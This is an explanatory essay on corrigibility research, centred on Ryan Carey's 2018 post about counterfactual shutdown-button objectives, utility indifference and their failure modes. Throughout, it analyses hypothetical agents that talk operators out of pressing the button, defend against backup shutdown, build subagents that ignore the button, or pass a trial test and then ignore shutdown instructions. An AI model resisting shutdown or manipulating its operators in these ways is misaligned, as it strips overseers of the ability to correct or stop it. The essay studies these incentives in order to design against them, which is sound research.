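# Ryan Carey's three problems with counterfactual corrigibility and utility indifference

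## The shutdown button and the counterfactual objective

Counterfactual corrigibility is a proposed way of writing an artificial agent's goal so that the agent obeys a shutdown button but has no reason to influence whether anyone presses it. The proposal belongs to research on corrigibility, an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown by its operators. Researchers developed the proposal in papers and forum posts, mostly between 2014 and 2018, by reasoning about idealised agents rather than existing AI systems. Ryan Carey's forum post of October 2018 describes three ways such a goal fails: the agent takes bad bets, defends itself against backup methods of shutdown, or becomes too sure that nobody will press the button. The objective Carey set out to repair looks odd at first, but its design responds to the failures of simpler objectives that came before it.

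### Two motives to interfere

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, gave the problem its standard form. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a first release in October 2014. Its announcement, *New paper* (2014), places Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the other three at MIRI.

By their definition, a corrigible agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to report the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new agents, which must also be corrigible.

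That is a lot to formalise, so Soares and colleagues narrowed it to a single button. The agent takes a first action. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, the agent observes which, and it takes a second action. The programmers have two utility functions to work with. (A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent picks whatever action has the highest expected number.) The normal goal, U_N, is a first and possibly flawed attempt at describing what the programmers want done. The shutdown goal, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one function that meets five criteria:

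1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself, or to bring a press about in some other way.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious combination is to score outcomes by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. Suppose a normal run scores 10 under U_N, an orderly shutdown scores 2 under U_S, and the operators will press the button with probability 0.5. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it puts some effort into talking the operators out of pressing, a normal run scores only 9, but the probability of a press falls to 0.1, and the expected score rises to 0.9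 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. The agent therefore tries to dissuade them because shutdown scores lower than a normal run, even though the calculation includes no term for survival.

Raising the reward for shutdown from 2 to 20 reverses the incentive. Leaving the button alone is then worth 15, while using the same effort to raise the chance of a press to 0.9 is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

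With these numbers, any shutdown reward from 7.75 to 10.25 is safe, because neither kind of interference would leave the agent better off. But this range shrinks towards exactly 10, the value of a normal run, as interference gets easier, and interference could be very easy for a very capable agent.

Soares and colleagues wanted a system with no incentive to delete its shutdown routine or mislead its programmers. Hard-coding the routine does not help if the agent can rewrite its own code, since the routine lowers its score and the agent would have reason to delete it. In their view, penalties for deception work little better, because the agent still gains from misleading its programmers and would look for methods that the definition of "deception" fails to cover.

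### Armstrong's compensating reward

If the shutdown reward has to match the value of carrying on, and nobody knows that value in advance, the agent's own estimates can set it. This is utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on a reference site for AI alignment, it was the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent that has taken first action a receives

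- U_N, if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + f(a), if somebody does,

where the compensating term is

f(a) = E[U_N | unpressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

E stands for an expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The first term of f gives the agent the value it would have expected from a normal run, and the second subtracts the value it expects to get under the shutdown goal. In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press is worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as no press.

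Two things follow. After a press the agent does shut down, because f depends only on the first action, which is over; adding a constant to every remaining option leaves their order as it was, and U_S decides. Before the press, the agent will not pay anything to change the odds. Whatever the probability p of a press, the expected value of the first action is

p × E[U_N | unpressed; a] + (1 − p) × E[U_N | unpressed; a] = E[U_N | unpressed; a].

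The probability has dropped out, but unfortunately so has U_S. The agent therefore makes the same calculation as an ordinary U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will ever press the button. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) calls this effective disbelief. For example, an agent whose reward after a coin lands heads doesn't depend on its actions will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent convinced that heads cannot happen.

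An agent that plans as if the button will stay up has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely on a shutdown command, but this would take slightly more time. Suppose that with this precaution a normal run is worth 10 and a shutdown 2, as before. Without it, a normal run is worth 10.1 and a shutdown, which leaves driverless machines moving, is worth −50. The compensation without the precaution is 10.1 − (−50) = 60.1, so a press is worth −50 + 60.1 = 10.1. The agent skips the precaution because 10.1 is more than the 10 it would get by taking it. The compensation offsets the harm of a shutdown however bad it is, so even a tiny saving is enough to make the agent skip the precaution. For the same reason, the agent would create a subagent that ignores the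 button, or remove the shutdown behaviour from its own code, if doing so saved anything.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives a casino version of the problem. A gambler must divide $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the gambler keeps. The attendant promises to top up the blue box to match the red one, so the gambler puts all the money in the red box. Arbital credits an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein for identifying the flaw, which it traces to the minus sign before the shutdown goal in the compensating term.

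A second fault matters more for later work. The agent maximises the value of U_N *given that* the button stays unpressed, and it can change what that condition implies. In a toy example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 under U_N if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But the agent can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then means heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which doesn't change the odds of heads but ensures that tails falls in the branch its objective disregards. Soares and colleagues compared this to "managing the news", a standard complaint against evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what it would be evidence for. They suggested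 that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, and left the details to later work.

### Setting the button from outside

This kind of counterfactual reasoning needs a causal model, which consists of a list of variables and, for each variable that depends on others, an equation that determines its value from theirs. For a shutdown button, the simplest model has three variables: whether the agent is malfunctioning, whether the button is down, and what the agent does next. The first affects the second because the operators watch for malfunctions, and the second affects the third because the agent reads the button.

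Suppose the agent malfunctions with probability 0.1, and the operators press the shutdown button with probability 0.9 if it malfunctions and 0.1 if it does not. A press with a malfunction and a press without one then each have probability 0.09, so someone who *observes* a press should raise their probability of a malfunction from 0.1 to 0.5.

Under the definition in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, an intervention, written do(pressed), instead gives the variable its new value and deletes the equation that normally determines it. The button is now down because the modeller put it down, whatever the operators saw. Variables downstream of the button still respond to it, but those upstream don't, so the chance of a malfunction under do(pressed) stays at 0.1.

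Chris Olah had the idea of using this operation to make an agent ignore one channel of influence, and Jessica Taylor helped formalise it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which was online by April 2016. The method uses two copies of the agent's behaviour. The first determines how likely the button is to be pressed. The second determines the outcome, with the button set by intervention to whatever state the first copy produced. The agent's behaviour is optimal if no change to the second copy alone would raise the score.

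Taylor's example has four actions. The agent can shut down at once; press its shutdown button and then shut down; make ten paperclips, which causes the humans to press the button; or destroy the button and make nine paperclips. If the button is not pressed, utility is the number of paperclips. If it is pressed, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button first, and 0 for making paperclips. The agent has no incentive to destroy the button, because with the button's state held at "unpressed", making ten paperclips is better than making nine. It has no incentive to press the button either, because with the state held at "pressed", shutting down at once is worth 10 rather than 5.

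So the agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but no single action is stable. If it shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and it should have made paperclips. If it makes paperclips, somebody presses the button, and it should have shut down. The only solution is to randomise between the two, with equal odds given these payoffs. Whichever action it takes, its actual utility is 0, less than it would have got from either form of tampering.

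### The lottery objection

Armstrong offered a simpler variant in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. Take the probability of each button state from the background evidence alone, so that the agent's choice of action cannot shift it, and then add up the expected results given each state. Reconstructed in symbols, the agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ_b P(b | e) × E[U | b, a, e],

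with b for the button state and e for the evidence. The weights are fixed, so the agent seems to have nothing to gain from the button.

Three years after the note, a commenter whose identity is unconfirmed showed that it does. The agent enters a lottery and commits itself to pushing the button if it loses. This leaves the weights P(b | e) unchanged, but an unpressed button now implies that the agent won. The commenter called such schemes "infinite improbability drives". Using the earlier numbers, suppose a win is worth 1,000 under U_N and has a one-in-a-million chance, and each button state has a weight of one half. The score rises from 6 to 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 2 = 501, though the agent still almost certainly loses the lottery. The comment also claims that good outcomes look near-certain given a *pressed* button. That seems to be a mistake, since a pressed button now means the agent lost,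 but the objection works without it.

This is the same problem as in the coin and arm example, and fixing the weights did not prevent it. In Arbital's version, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25%. By committing to press the button if and only if the asteroid strikes, the agent can act as though it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%.

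The problem comes from conditioning on the button's state. Replacing "given that the button is unpressed" with do(unpressed) makes the agent's commitment irrelevant, because the intervention deletes the equation by which losing the lottery would cause the button to be pressed. The ticket again has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the value of a normal run rises from 10 to about 10.001, an increase that matches what a free ticket is worth.

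### The equal-weight score

Fixed weights and interventions together give the objective at the centre of Carey's post. For a policy π, meaning a complete plan of what to do in every situation, the score is

½ E[U_N | do(unpressed), π] + ½ E[U_S | do(pressed), π].

Taylor set out a concrete mechanism for the counterfactual objective in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, posted in May 2016. The mechanism uses a three-sided die that is hidden from the agent, though the agent can see the button. With a tiny probability ε, the die activates a device that keeps the button from going down. With the same probability, it activates a device that pushes the button down. Otherwise it does nothing. The agent's utility is half of U_N if the first device is active, half of U_S if the second is active, and zero otherwise, which is nearly always.

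Such an agent has no reason to use weapons, threats or persuasion to control the button, because they cannot change the button's state in the only cases that count towards its score. It still obeys the button because, when it sees the button go down, it can rule out the device that holds the button up, and the only remaining case that counts is the one scored by U_S. Taylor adds that before the moment of decision the agent will gather resources and put off important choices, since it will soon learn which goal to pursue. The weight can also differ from one half, and moving nearly all of it to U_N gives a variant of utility indifference.

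The three plans from the earlier examples show the difference between the objectives. In each column the agent picks the plan with the highest number.

| Plan | Normal run (U_N) | Shutdown (U_S) | Chance of a press | U_N or U_S, uncorrected | Utility indifference | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build machinery that obeys the button, leave the operators alone | 10 | 2 | 50% | 6 | 10 | 6 |
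| Build the same machinery, talk the operators out of pressing | 9 | 2 | 10% | 8.3 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Build machinery that ignores the button | 10.1 | −50 | 50% | −19.95 | 10.1 | −19.95 |

The uncorrected combination favours persuading the operators, and utility indifference favours the dangerous machinery. Only the equal-weight score ranks the first plan highest. Persuasion lowers the first term by a point and gains nothing in return, because neither weight depends on the real chance of a press. The dangerous machinery scores badly because half the score always depends on what happens after a press, and no compensation offsets the damage.

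The guarantee is limited, though, because "equal" weight means little until somebody decides how many points of U_S are worth a point of U_N. In the table, a gain of 0.1 cannot outweigh a loss of 52, but a gain of 60 could, and the agent would then build the dangerous machines. The agent also has a reason to maintain only part of the shutdown mechanism. A cut wire between the button and the agent's controls lowers the second term, so the agent has a reason to mend it. But a button too stiff for any human to push lowers neither term, since do(pressed) puts it down regardless, so the agent has no incentive to repair the button itself, which the 2015 definition requires.

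### Carey's post and where its problems came from

MIRI (2017) reported a new paper on incorrigibility by Carey, then an assistant researcher there, and Carey's departure to work with Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute. LessWrong, a discussion forum, dates Carey's post "Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility: bad bets, defending against backstops, and overconfidence" to 21 October 2018 in its list of posts under the username RyanCarey. The post is also on the AI Alignment Forum, a members' site for researchers that cross-posts everything to LessWrong. Two weeks after the post's date, Shah (2018) reported the forum's official launch in *Alignment Newsletter #31*.

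Two of the three problems were more than two years old by then. Taylor described both in a post in May 2016. The first is the bad bets, trades that look good only because the score's weights differ from the real probabilities. The second is the agent's resistance to a backstop, a second means of stopping it if the button fails. Taylor thanks "Eliezer" (Yudkowsky) for pointing out the second problem. Soares and colleagues had touched on the first in 2015, remarking in passing that a newer version of Armstrong's method still led agents to take bad gambles.

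Overconfidence is Carey's own addition. It arises from Carey's change to the score to deal with the other two problems, and it is why the post's final proposal sets a minimum weight on shutdown. A commenter on Armstrong's note had earlier come close to identifying the problem, warning that an agent with badly chosen fixed probabilities could be confident that nobody would press the button, and so make no effort to check whether anybody had.

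## Bad bets and defending against backstops

Both of Taylor's problems arise from the hidden die. The die can stand in for an intervention only if neither the agent nor the operators can affect the roll, and the roll can affect the world only by moving the button. In *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, Armstrong (2015) had already suggested building counterfactuals from events of this kind, such as a chaotic process or an old result that was recorded but not yet revealed.

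Given both properties, the worlds where the die holds the button up are a fair sample of all worlds, with the usual mix of sound and malfunctioning agents and of calm and worried operators. The average of U_N across them is therefore E[U_N | do(unpressed), π]. The same holds for U_S in the worlds where the die pushes the button down. The agent's expected utility is therefore the equal-weight score multiplied by ε, the tiny probability of each forcing result. Because ε scales every policy's score equally, the agent makes the same choices as one that maximises the equal-weight score.

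But fair sampling also separates the press from people's reasons for pressing. In the earlier example, the agent can work out that a press raises the probability of a malfunction from 0.1 to about 0.5. However, people cause nearly all presses, and the presses they cause don't count toward the agent's score. The die causes the presses that do count, and the probability of a malfunction given one of those is still 0.1. The agent therefore plans as if a press had nothing to do with what the operators saw or wanted. Armstrong's *Translation “counterfactual”* identifies the same flaw: a press by a human and a press forced by a random event are different events, so the expected rewards after them generally differ.

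### Betting against the evidence

A comment under *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* illustrates the drawback of this. An agent watches a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, the button goes down if the coin landed heads and stays up if it landed tails. A paperclip earns α if the button goes down, a staple earns β if the button stays up, and the other combinations earn nothing. The agent should obviously make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. By the commenter's calculation, it can choose this strategy only if α equals β, and even then the strategy just ties with the others.

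To put illustrative numbers on it, let α be 3 and β be 2.

| Strategy | Score under the objective | Real expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always a staple | 1 | 1 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 1.25 | 0 |

The agent makes paperclips however the coin lands. In each imagined case the intervention sets the button, so the coin carries no information about the button, and the strategy that always succeeds gets the same score as the one that always fails. The problem is that the objective leaves out the correlation between the coin and the button. The weights don't cause it, since the real chance of a press is exactly one half.

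One reply under the post defended this behaviour, arguing that the coin matters only through the button and that the agent was meant to ignore effects through the button. The first commenter answered that a good solution should also make the agent react to signs of a coming press without trying to influence it. If people reach for the button several turns before they press it, a well-built agent would infer that its goal was probably wrong and begin a safe shutdown before it did more damage. The commenter added that Taylor knew of a version that did this but was not reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent would not endorse its own way of making decisions. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, another LessWrong post, accepts the same limitation in its own design, in which the AI "will ignore a human hand moving towards the button" and switches off only when the button is pressed.

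Carey's version has a finger on the button and a coupon for sale. The numbers that follow are again an illustration. Suppose a press is 99% likely once the finger is there, and the coupon pays 1 unit of resources if the button stays up. Suppose also that both goals are linear in resources, so that each extra unit adds one point to U_N or to U_S. At a price c, the agent gains 1 − c in the imagined case where the button stays up and loses c in the case where it goes down. The purchase changes its score by

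½(1 − c) − ½c = ½ − c,

so it will pay anything up to 0.5. The coupon is really worth 0.01. The finger makes no difference to the agent's price because it turns up equally often in both imagined cases.

Taylor imagined a nearby agent with more conventional beliefs offering such bets. At a price of 0.4, the seller would make an average profit of 0.39 per coupon. The buying agent could lose this way without holding any false beliefs. If asked for the probability of a press, it could correctly answer 99% and still buy the coupon.

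Replacing the one-half with the real overall probability of a press doesn't help either. Suppose operators press the button in 10% of runs, so the normal goal gets a weight of 0.9. When the finger arrives, the agent still applies that weight and will now pay up to 0.9 for the coupon.

The same problem arises without coupons, because any preparation is a bet on what will happen. After a press, a precaution might lower U_S by 2 points but prevent a loss of 10 if the agent is malfunctioning. The real probability of a malfunction is 0.5, so the precaution has an expected benefit of 5 points and the agent should take it. But the agent uses a probability of 0.1, calculates an expected benefit of 1 point, and skips the precaution.

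The harm from these bets depends on how many resources each goal needs. If U_S is an ordinary production goal, such as manufacturing tables (Carey's example of a resource-hungry task), every unit lost on a coupon means fewer tables. Shutting down should need much less. Suppose it takes 5 units and the agent has 100. The agent then loses nothing under U_S by gambling away the other 95, so it will pay almost a full unit for each coupon. This is a worse bet in money terms, but it leaves the agent enough to shut down. The operators may still mind losing the 95 units, which the agent has no reason to keep under U_S unless U_S includes a term for them.

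When a press is unlikely, an agent that always gives shutdown half the weight makes the opposite error and puts too many resources into preparing for a press. A shutdown goal that takes few resources to achieve does solve this problem, because once the agent has all it needs to shut down properly, further preparation adds nothing to the score.

### When the button jams

The second problem is that the agent has a reason to prevent people from using a backstop if the shutdown button fails. Half of the agent's score comes from worlds where the button stays up even if someone pushes it. In some of those worlds, the operators push the button to turn the agent off, see nothing happen, and would then turn to a backstop, such as bombs (Taylor's example) or dismantling the machine. Either would stop the agent from achieving U_N.

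Paul Christiano had raised much the same worry in February 2015, in a comment under Armstrong's post. The design under discussion had a button that would set off explosives with a probability of 99.9999%, and an AI that planned as if they would never go off. Christiano pointed out that such an AI's behaviour is very sensitive to what humans do in extremely improbable cases. If the button practically always works but fails this time, the humans will "probably panic and turn off the machine anyway".

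Suppose the operators are certain to push the button and will dismantle the agent if the button jams, which would lower U_N by 100 units. A defence built beforehand would prevent this, but would lower U_N by 10 units whether or not the button jams. An agent that gives a jam a weight of one half values that protection at 50 units, so it builds the defence. If the real chance of a jam is one in ten thousand, the defence prevents an average loss of only 0.01 units. An agent using the real odds would build it only if the chance of a jam were above 10%.

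The defence need not be physical, and Taylor's own example is psychological manipulation. That is awkward for the equal-weight score, whose main attraction was that it removed the motive to talk the operators out of pressing. In the earlier table, leaving them alone scored 6 and persuading them scored 5.5. Now add a backstop that reduces a normal run to 0 whenever somebody pushes the button and it stays up. If the agent leaves the operators alone, they push half the time, and the score is

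½ × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) + ½ × 2 = 3.5.

If it persuades them, the chance of a push drops to 0.1 and the score is

½ × (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0) + ½ × 2 = 5.05.

Although the agent gains nothing by keeping the button unpressed, it gains a lot by keeping the operators from wanting to press it, because operators who never try won't discover that the button has jammed. The backstop therefore brings back the incentive to manipulate the operators that the objective was designed to remove.

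A similar problem arises when the die roll triggers the button and nobody wanted a shutdown. The operators find a working agent idle for no apparent reason and will probably restart it. *Humans get different counterfactuals*, another post by Armstrong, describes this reaction to an AI that fails to turn on, where people are embarrassed and turn it on anyway. If U_S rewards staying off, the agent has a reason to make itself hard to restart.

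Taylor considered telling people not to use a backstop such as bombs if the button fails, but rejected the idea as "both brittle and unrealistic". Given the numbers above, it does seem brittle, because the agent gains by defending itself whenever it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that people will push the button and then resort to dismantling. If the defence takes 1 unit instead of 10, the threshold falls to 2%, and a few well-chosen words to an operator might take very little. People would also have to follow the instruction just after trying and failing to stop a machine, when doing so would be hardest.

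*Humans get different counterfactuals* offers a more careful way of managing people's reactions. Armstrong adds a second, ordinary fault that blocks the signal 1% of the time and that people cannot distinguish from the rare event the AI's objective relies on. If the rare event has a probability of one in a million, only about one failure in ten thousand is the rare kind. People will reasonably assume the ordinary fault, and because a 1% failure is worth planning for, they can commit in advance to a calm response. Armstrong excludes cases where the rare event is itself hideously dangerous, such as the release of an unfriendly AI. A stop button that fails while people are trying to stop a dangerous agent seems close to that exception. The method also addresses only panic, and people may have calm reasons to use the backstop.

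Taylor traced both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all of the real probability, which lies in worlds where the die does nothing. The agent therefore acts on strange beliefs about how the button's state correlates with people's intentions and behaviour. Arbital records a similar suspicion that Olah and Taylor's earlier rule may misbehave because it gives the actual world little or no probability. Raising the chance of each forcing result to 10% would get people used to jams, but the agent would still ignore the other 80% of cases and still pay up to 0.5 for the coupon. Taylor thought it would be better to find a form of indifference that did not use causal counterfactuals, even ones simulated by a rare event, but was quite unsure whether one existed.

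### Armstrong's alternatives

Armstrong tried at least two alternatives. The method in *Translation “counterfactual”* loosens the connection between the button and the goal. It needs no unlikely events and leaves the agent's beliefs about the future correct. Suppose the agent does something that raises the chance of a press from 1/2 to 3/4. A press then switches the goal only two times in three, which keeps the overall chance of a switch at 1/2. The agent has nothing to gain from changing the odds of a press, but one press in three now does nothing. This is a serious defect in a shutdown button. If the agent's misbehaviour raised the chance of a press from 1% to certainty, 99 presses in 100 would do nothing.

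Stratified indifference is more elaborate. Armstrong's *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (2017) starts from what is in effect the backstop problem. An indifferent AI treats a world where humans change its goal the same as one where they try to and fail, and in the second world people are panicking and trying again. LessWrong dates the post to 23 May 2017, but the idea is older, since a list of links under *Simplified explanation of stratification* includes a comment on the post from August 2016.

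The simplified explanation asks the reader to imagine that people have written the AI's true goal, either u or v, on a piece of paper, which the AI will read in an hour. An ordinary maximiser would overwrite the paper with whichever goal was easier to achieve. Armstrong's agent instead pursues the goal that the paper *would have* named if the agent had done nothing. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the score of an action a is

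P(u chosen | ∅) × E_∅,u[u | a] + P(v chosen | ∅) × E_∅,v[v | a],

where E_∅,u is an average over the worlds in which people would have chosen u had the agent done nothing, and E_∅,v is the same for v. Overwriting the paper doesn't change which worlds those are. It can even lower the score, because the agent's future self would read the altered paper and pursue the wrong goal.

Armstrong tests the rule on a lottery. People are equally likely to choose u or v, and the AI holds a ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can raise the chosen goal to 1. Otherwise u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. If the AI doesn't interfere with the choice, its expected utility is 0.1 when people choose u and 0.55 when they choose v, an average of 0.325. But it could force people to choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses. Under an objective that merely fixes the weights on u and v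 at one half, this would score ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75, so the AI would do it.

Under stratified indifference, the AI gains nothing from the trick in the worlds where people would have chosen u, which are still worth 0.1. In the worlds where they would have chosen v, a winning ticket now goes towards u, so v averages 0.5 instead of 0.55. The total is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3. This is less than the 0.325 the AI expects without the trick, so it leaves the choice alone.

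The rule also does better on the coupon. If the finger is on the button for reasons unrelated to the agent, the rule gives 99% of the weight to worlds where people press, so the coupon is worth 0.01, as it should be. The rule also doesn't give half its weight to a jam that almost never happens, so it avoids the cause that Taylor identified.

The agent can also fail to obey the button. In comments under Armstrong's post, Taylor first asked whether people would ever shut down an AI that did nothing. If not, shutdown gets almost no weight. Taylor then supposed that some operators are impatient and would switch off even an idle AI, while patient ones would not. The agent tries to work out which kind it has, and a press matters only as evidence of this. If the agent does something so alarming that both kinds would press the button, it learns nothing about their patience from the press, so it carries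 on. Taylor concluded that the agent would sometimes "just ignore the shutdown signal", and Armstrong agreed.

*Simplified explanation of stratification* concedes the same point. If people change their minds for reasons independent of the AI, the rule respects the change. If they change their minds because they see the AI behaving badly, the rule gives them no way to intervene, even though bad behaviour is the main reason to have a shutdown button. Armstrong suspected that this might be fundamentally hard to fix, because a causal graph may not distinguish people who learn from an AI's behaviour from people the AI manipulates. The agent also regains a motive to resist a backstop. If only 1% of operators would have switched off an idle agent, U_N keeps 99% of the weight, and the defence that prevents a loss of 100 units is worth 99 units.

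Armstrong described another oddity in *The non-indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference*. In its example, whichever goal people choose is worth 0 and the other is worth 1, unless the AI takes an action that swaps the two values. The AI takes that action, raising its score from 0 to 1. Armstrong considered this sensible, since the AI is in effect waiting until the choice is clear and then pursuing the chosen goal, but admitted that it didn't fit the idea of indifference.

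## Overconfidence and the lower-bounded repair

Taylor had wondered whether indifference could do without causal counterfactuals. Carey kept them, but changed which variables the interventions set and how much weight each counterfactual case gets. This fixes much of the trouble with coupons and backstops. But it also lets the agent's mistaken beliefs about the button affect its goal, so Carey needed a second change to limit the damage.

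### Weighting the finger and the button together

The equal-weight score intervenes on the button alone. Carey's first repair intervenes on the human's behaviour and the button together, and gives each combination a weight equal to its probability. The button's state still decides which goal applies. Reconstructed in symbols, the agent picks the policy π that maximises

Σ_(h,b) P₀(h, b) × E[U_b | do(h, b), π],

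with h for what the human does, b for the button's state, U_b for the goal that goes with that state, and P₀ for probabilities that don't depend on π.

Suppose, as an illustration, that operators put a finger on the button in 10% of runs, that the button then goes down 99 times in 100, and that it never goes down otherwise. "Finger, pressed" gets a weight of 0.099, "finger, unpressed" gets 0.001, and "no finger, unpressed" gets 0.9. Once the agent sees a finger, the last case has no bearing on what it does next, and "pressed" counts 99 times as much as "unpressed". A plan to buy the coupon at price c whenever a finger appears changes the score by

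0.001 × (1 − c) − 0.099 × c = 0.001 − 0.1c,

so the agent will pay at most 0.01, which is what the coupon is worth. With equal weights it would have paid 0.5.

A comment under *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* had raised the worry that an agent whose weights respond to evidence might expect to revise them later, and so rewrite itself to keep its present weights fixed. Carey's version seems to avoid this because its weights never change. The agent behaves like an ordinary maximiser that believes an outside lottery will draw the finger and the button together, and it treats seeing a finger only as evidence about the draw.

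The weights must not depend on the policy under evaluation, or the agent would again gain by talking the operators out of pressing the button. The probabilities could instead come from a reference policy that the designers fix in advance. Using a reference policy runs the risk that the commenter on Armstrong's note pointed out, for instance if the policy is to act at random and people never feel a need to press the button.

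Taylor suggested the alternative of solving for the weights and the policy together, as in the four-action paperclip game. A comment under *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* gives a worked ten-turn version, in which people press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. The agent again has to randomise. With probability 5/9 it works until the button is pressed, and otherwise it shuts down at once. Its own score is about 5.6, but its real expected utility is about 1.1. Carey thought the choice between the two sources made no difference to the repair.

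The backstop problem shrinks too. Suppose the defence that prevents a loss of 100 units if people dismantle the agent after a jam also lowers utility by 10 units whichever goal applies. When someone is about to press the button, the weight on "unpressed" is now 0.01 instead of 0.5. The defence's expected benefit therefore falls from 50 units to 1, and the agent doesn't build it. The agent would still build a defence that lowered utility by only 0.5 units.

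The agent also loses its motive to talk operators out of pressing the button, because the intervention sets their behaviour whatever the agent says. With the earlier figures of a push in half of runs and a jam in one push out of 100, leaving the operators alone scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.495 × 2 = 5.99, and persuading them scores 5.49.

The agent still makes some bad bets after this change. In each counterfactual, the intervention now sets the finger's movement as well as the button's state, so the movement gives the agent no evidence about why the operators would press the button. In the earlier malfunction example, the agent therefore still skips the precaution. Designers could add the malfunction to the variables that the intervention sets, but then the agent would have no reason to prevent malfunctions. Carey expected other questionable bets to remain, and suggested that some might be desirable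 or even necessary.

### After a jam

All of this concerns preparations that the agent makes before it knows whether the button will work. Once it sees somebody push a button that stays up, it is in the case with a weight of 0.001, and only U_N is at stake there. A plan to build the defence at that point, and not before, changes the score by

0.001 × (100 − 10) = 0.09.

That is tiny but positive, and it would stay positive at any weight above zero because the weight multiplies both the loss and the gain.

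Carey conceded much of this. He accepted that a superintelligent maximiser would still defend itself, but thought such a system would be hard to make safe anyway. He did not expect a milder optimiser, which settles for a good enough plan, to defend itself. The numbers support this claim about milder optimisers only if the agent judges its whole plan in advance. In that case, an agent that accepts any plan within one unit of the best score can ignore the 0.09 units it would gain from the defence. If it decides again after the jam, the defence is worth 90 units, and even a fairly unambitious agent might choose it.

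### When the agent rules out a press

If the weights depend on the agent's beliefs, errors in those beliefs also affect the weights. Suppose maintaining the link between the button and the agent's controls lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and the link is worth 1 if somebody presses the button. With equal weights, the agent values the link at 0.5 and maintains it. With probability weights, it values the link at the probability it assigns to a press. If a faulty model puts that probability at 0.001, the agent values the link at less than the 0.01 it would lose by maintaining it, even if the real probability is one half.

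An error like this is most likely in a malfunctioning agent, so the shutdown button fails in the main case operators want it for. Carey considered this objection fatal to the first repair.

Carey had made a similar argument a year earlier about a different kind of agent. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and an AI share one reward function, but only the human knows it, so the AI has to learn it from the human's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell had shown in *The Off-Switch Game* that such an AI has a reason to let the human switch it off, since it can learn something about the reward from the human's decision.

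*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the result with an example from Russell. An assistant called Rob thinks a hotel booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because Alice will approve 60% of the time, the booking is then worth 30 on average, and a refusal is worth 0. But if Rob thinks the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so Rob gains very little by asking. Neth calculates that Rob will then book without asking if Alice's answers mislead more than about 1.2% of the time.

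Rob's beliefs may be sound in that example, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens when an AI's beliefs are unsound. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a parameter that only the human knows. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the AI read the −50 as 54.

Although the faulty AI is properly uncertain about the parameter, it prefers the risky action whatever the parameter is, so nothing it learns about the parameter can change its choice. In 5% of games the human loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average with any strategy.

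A shutdown option doesn't help if the AI can refuse it, but hard-coded obedience does. The human can then recommend the safe action and shut down any AI that takes the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. The losses return if the AI can avoid the button altogether. Carey then tried rewarding the AI for shutting down, but with a large reward it shuts down even when it is working properly, and the game is worth nothing. A simple form of Armstrong's compensation works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the AI's utility, but fails if avoiding it brings a slight gain, for instance because the AI can reuse the button's parts. Avoiding the button for such a gain is much like dropping the shutdown link to save 0.01.

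One proposal has the AI test its own model first. The AI follows the human's suggestions for a trial period, then acts independently only if it predicted them well. Carey imagined an AI that cannot tell a particular good action from a bad one and gives both the same name. It predicts the human's suggestions perfectly, so it passes the test, but it takes the bad action from then on. If the good action was shutting down, the AI permanently ignores shutdown instructions.

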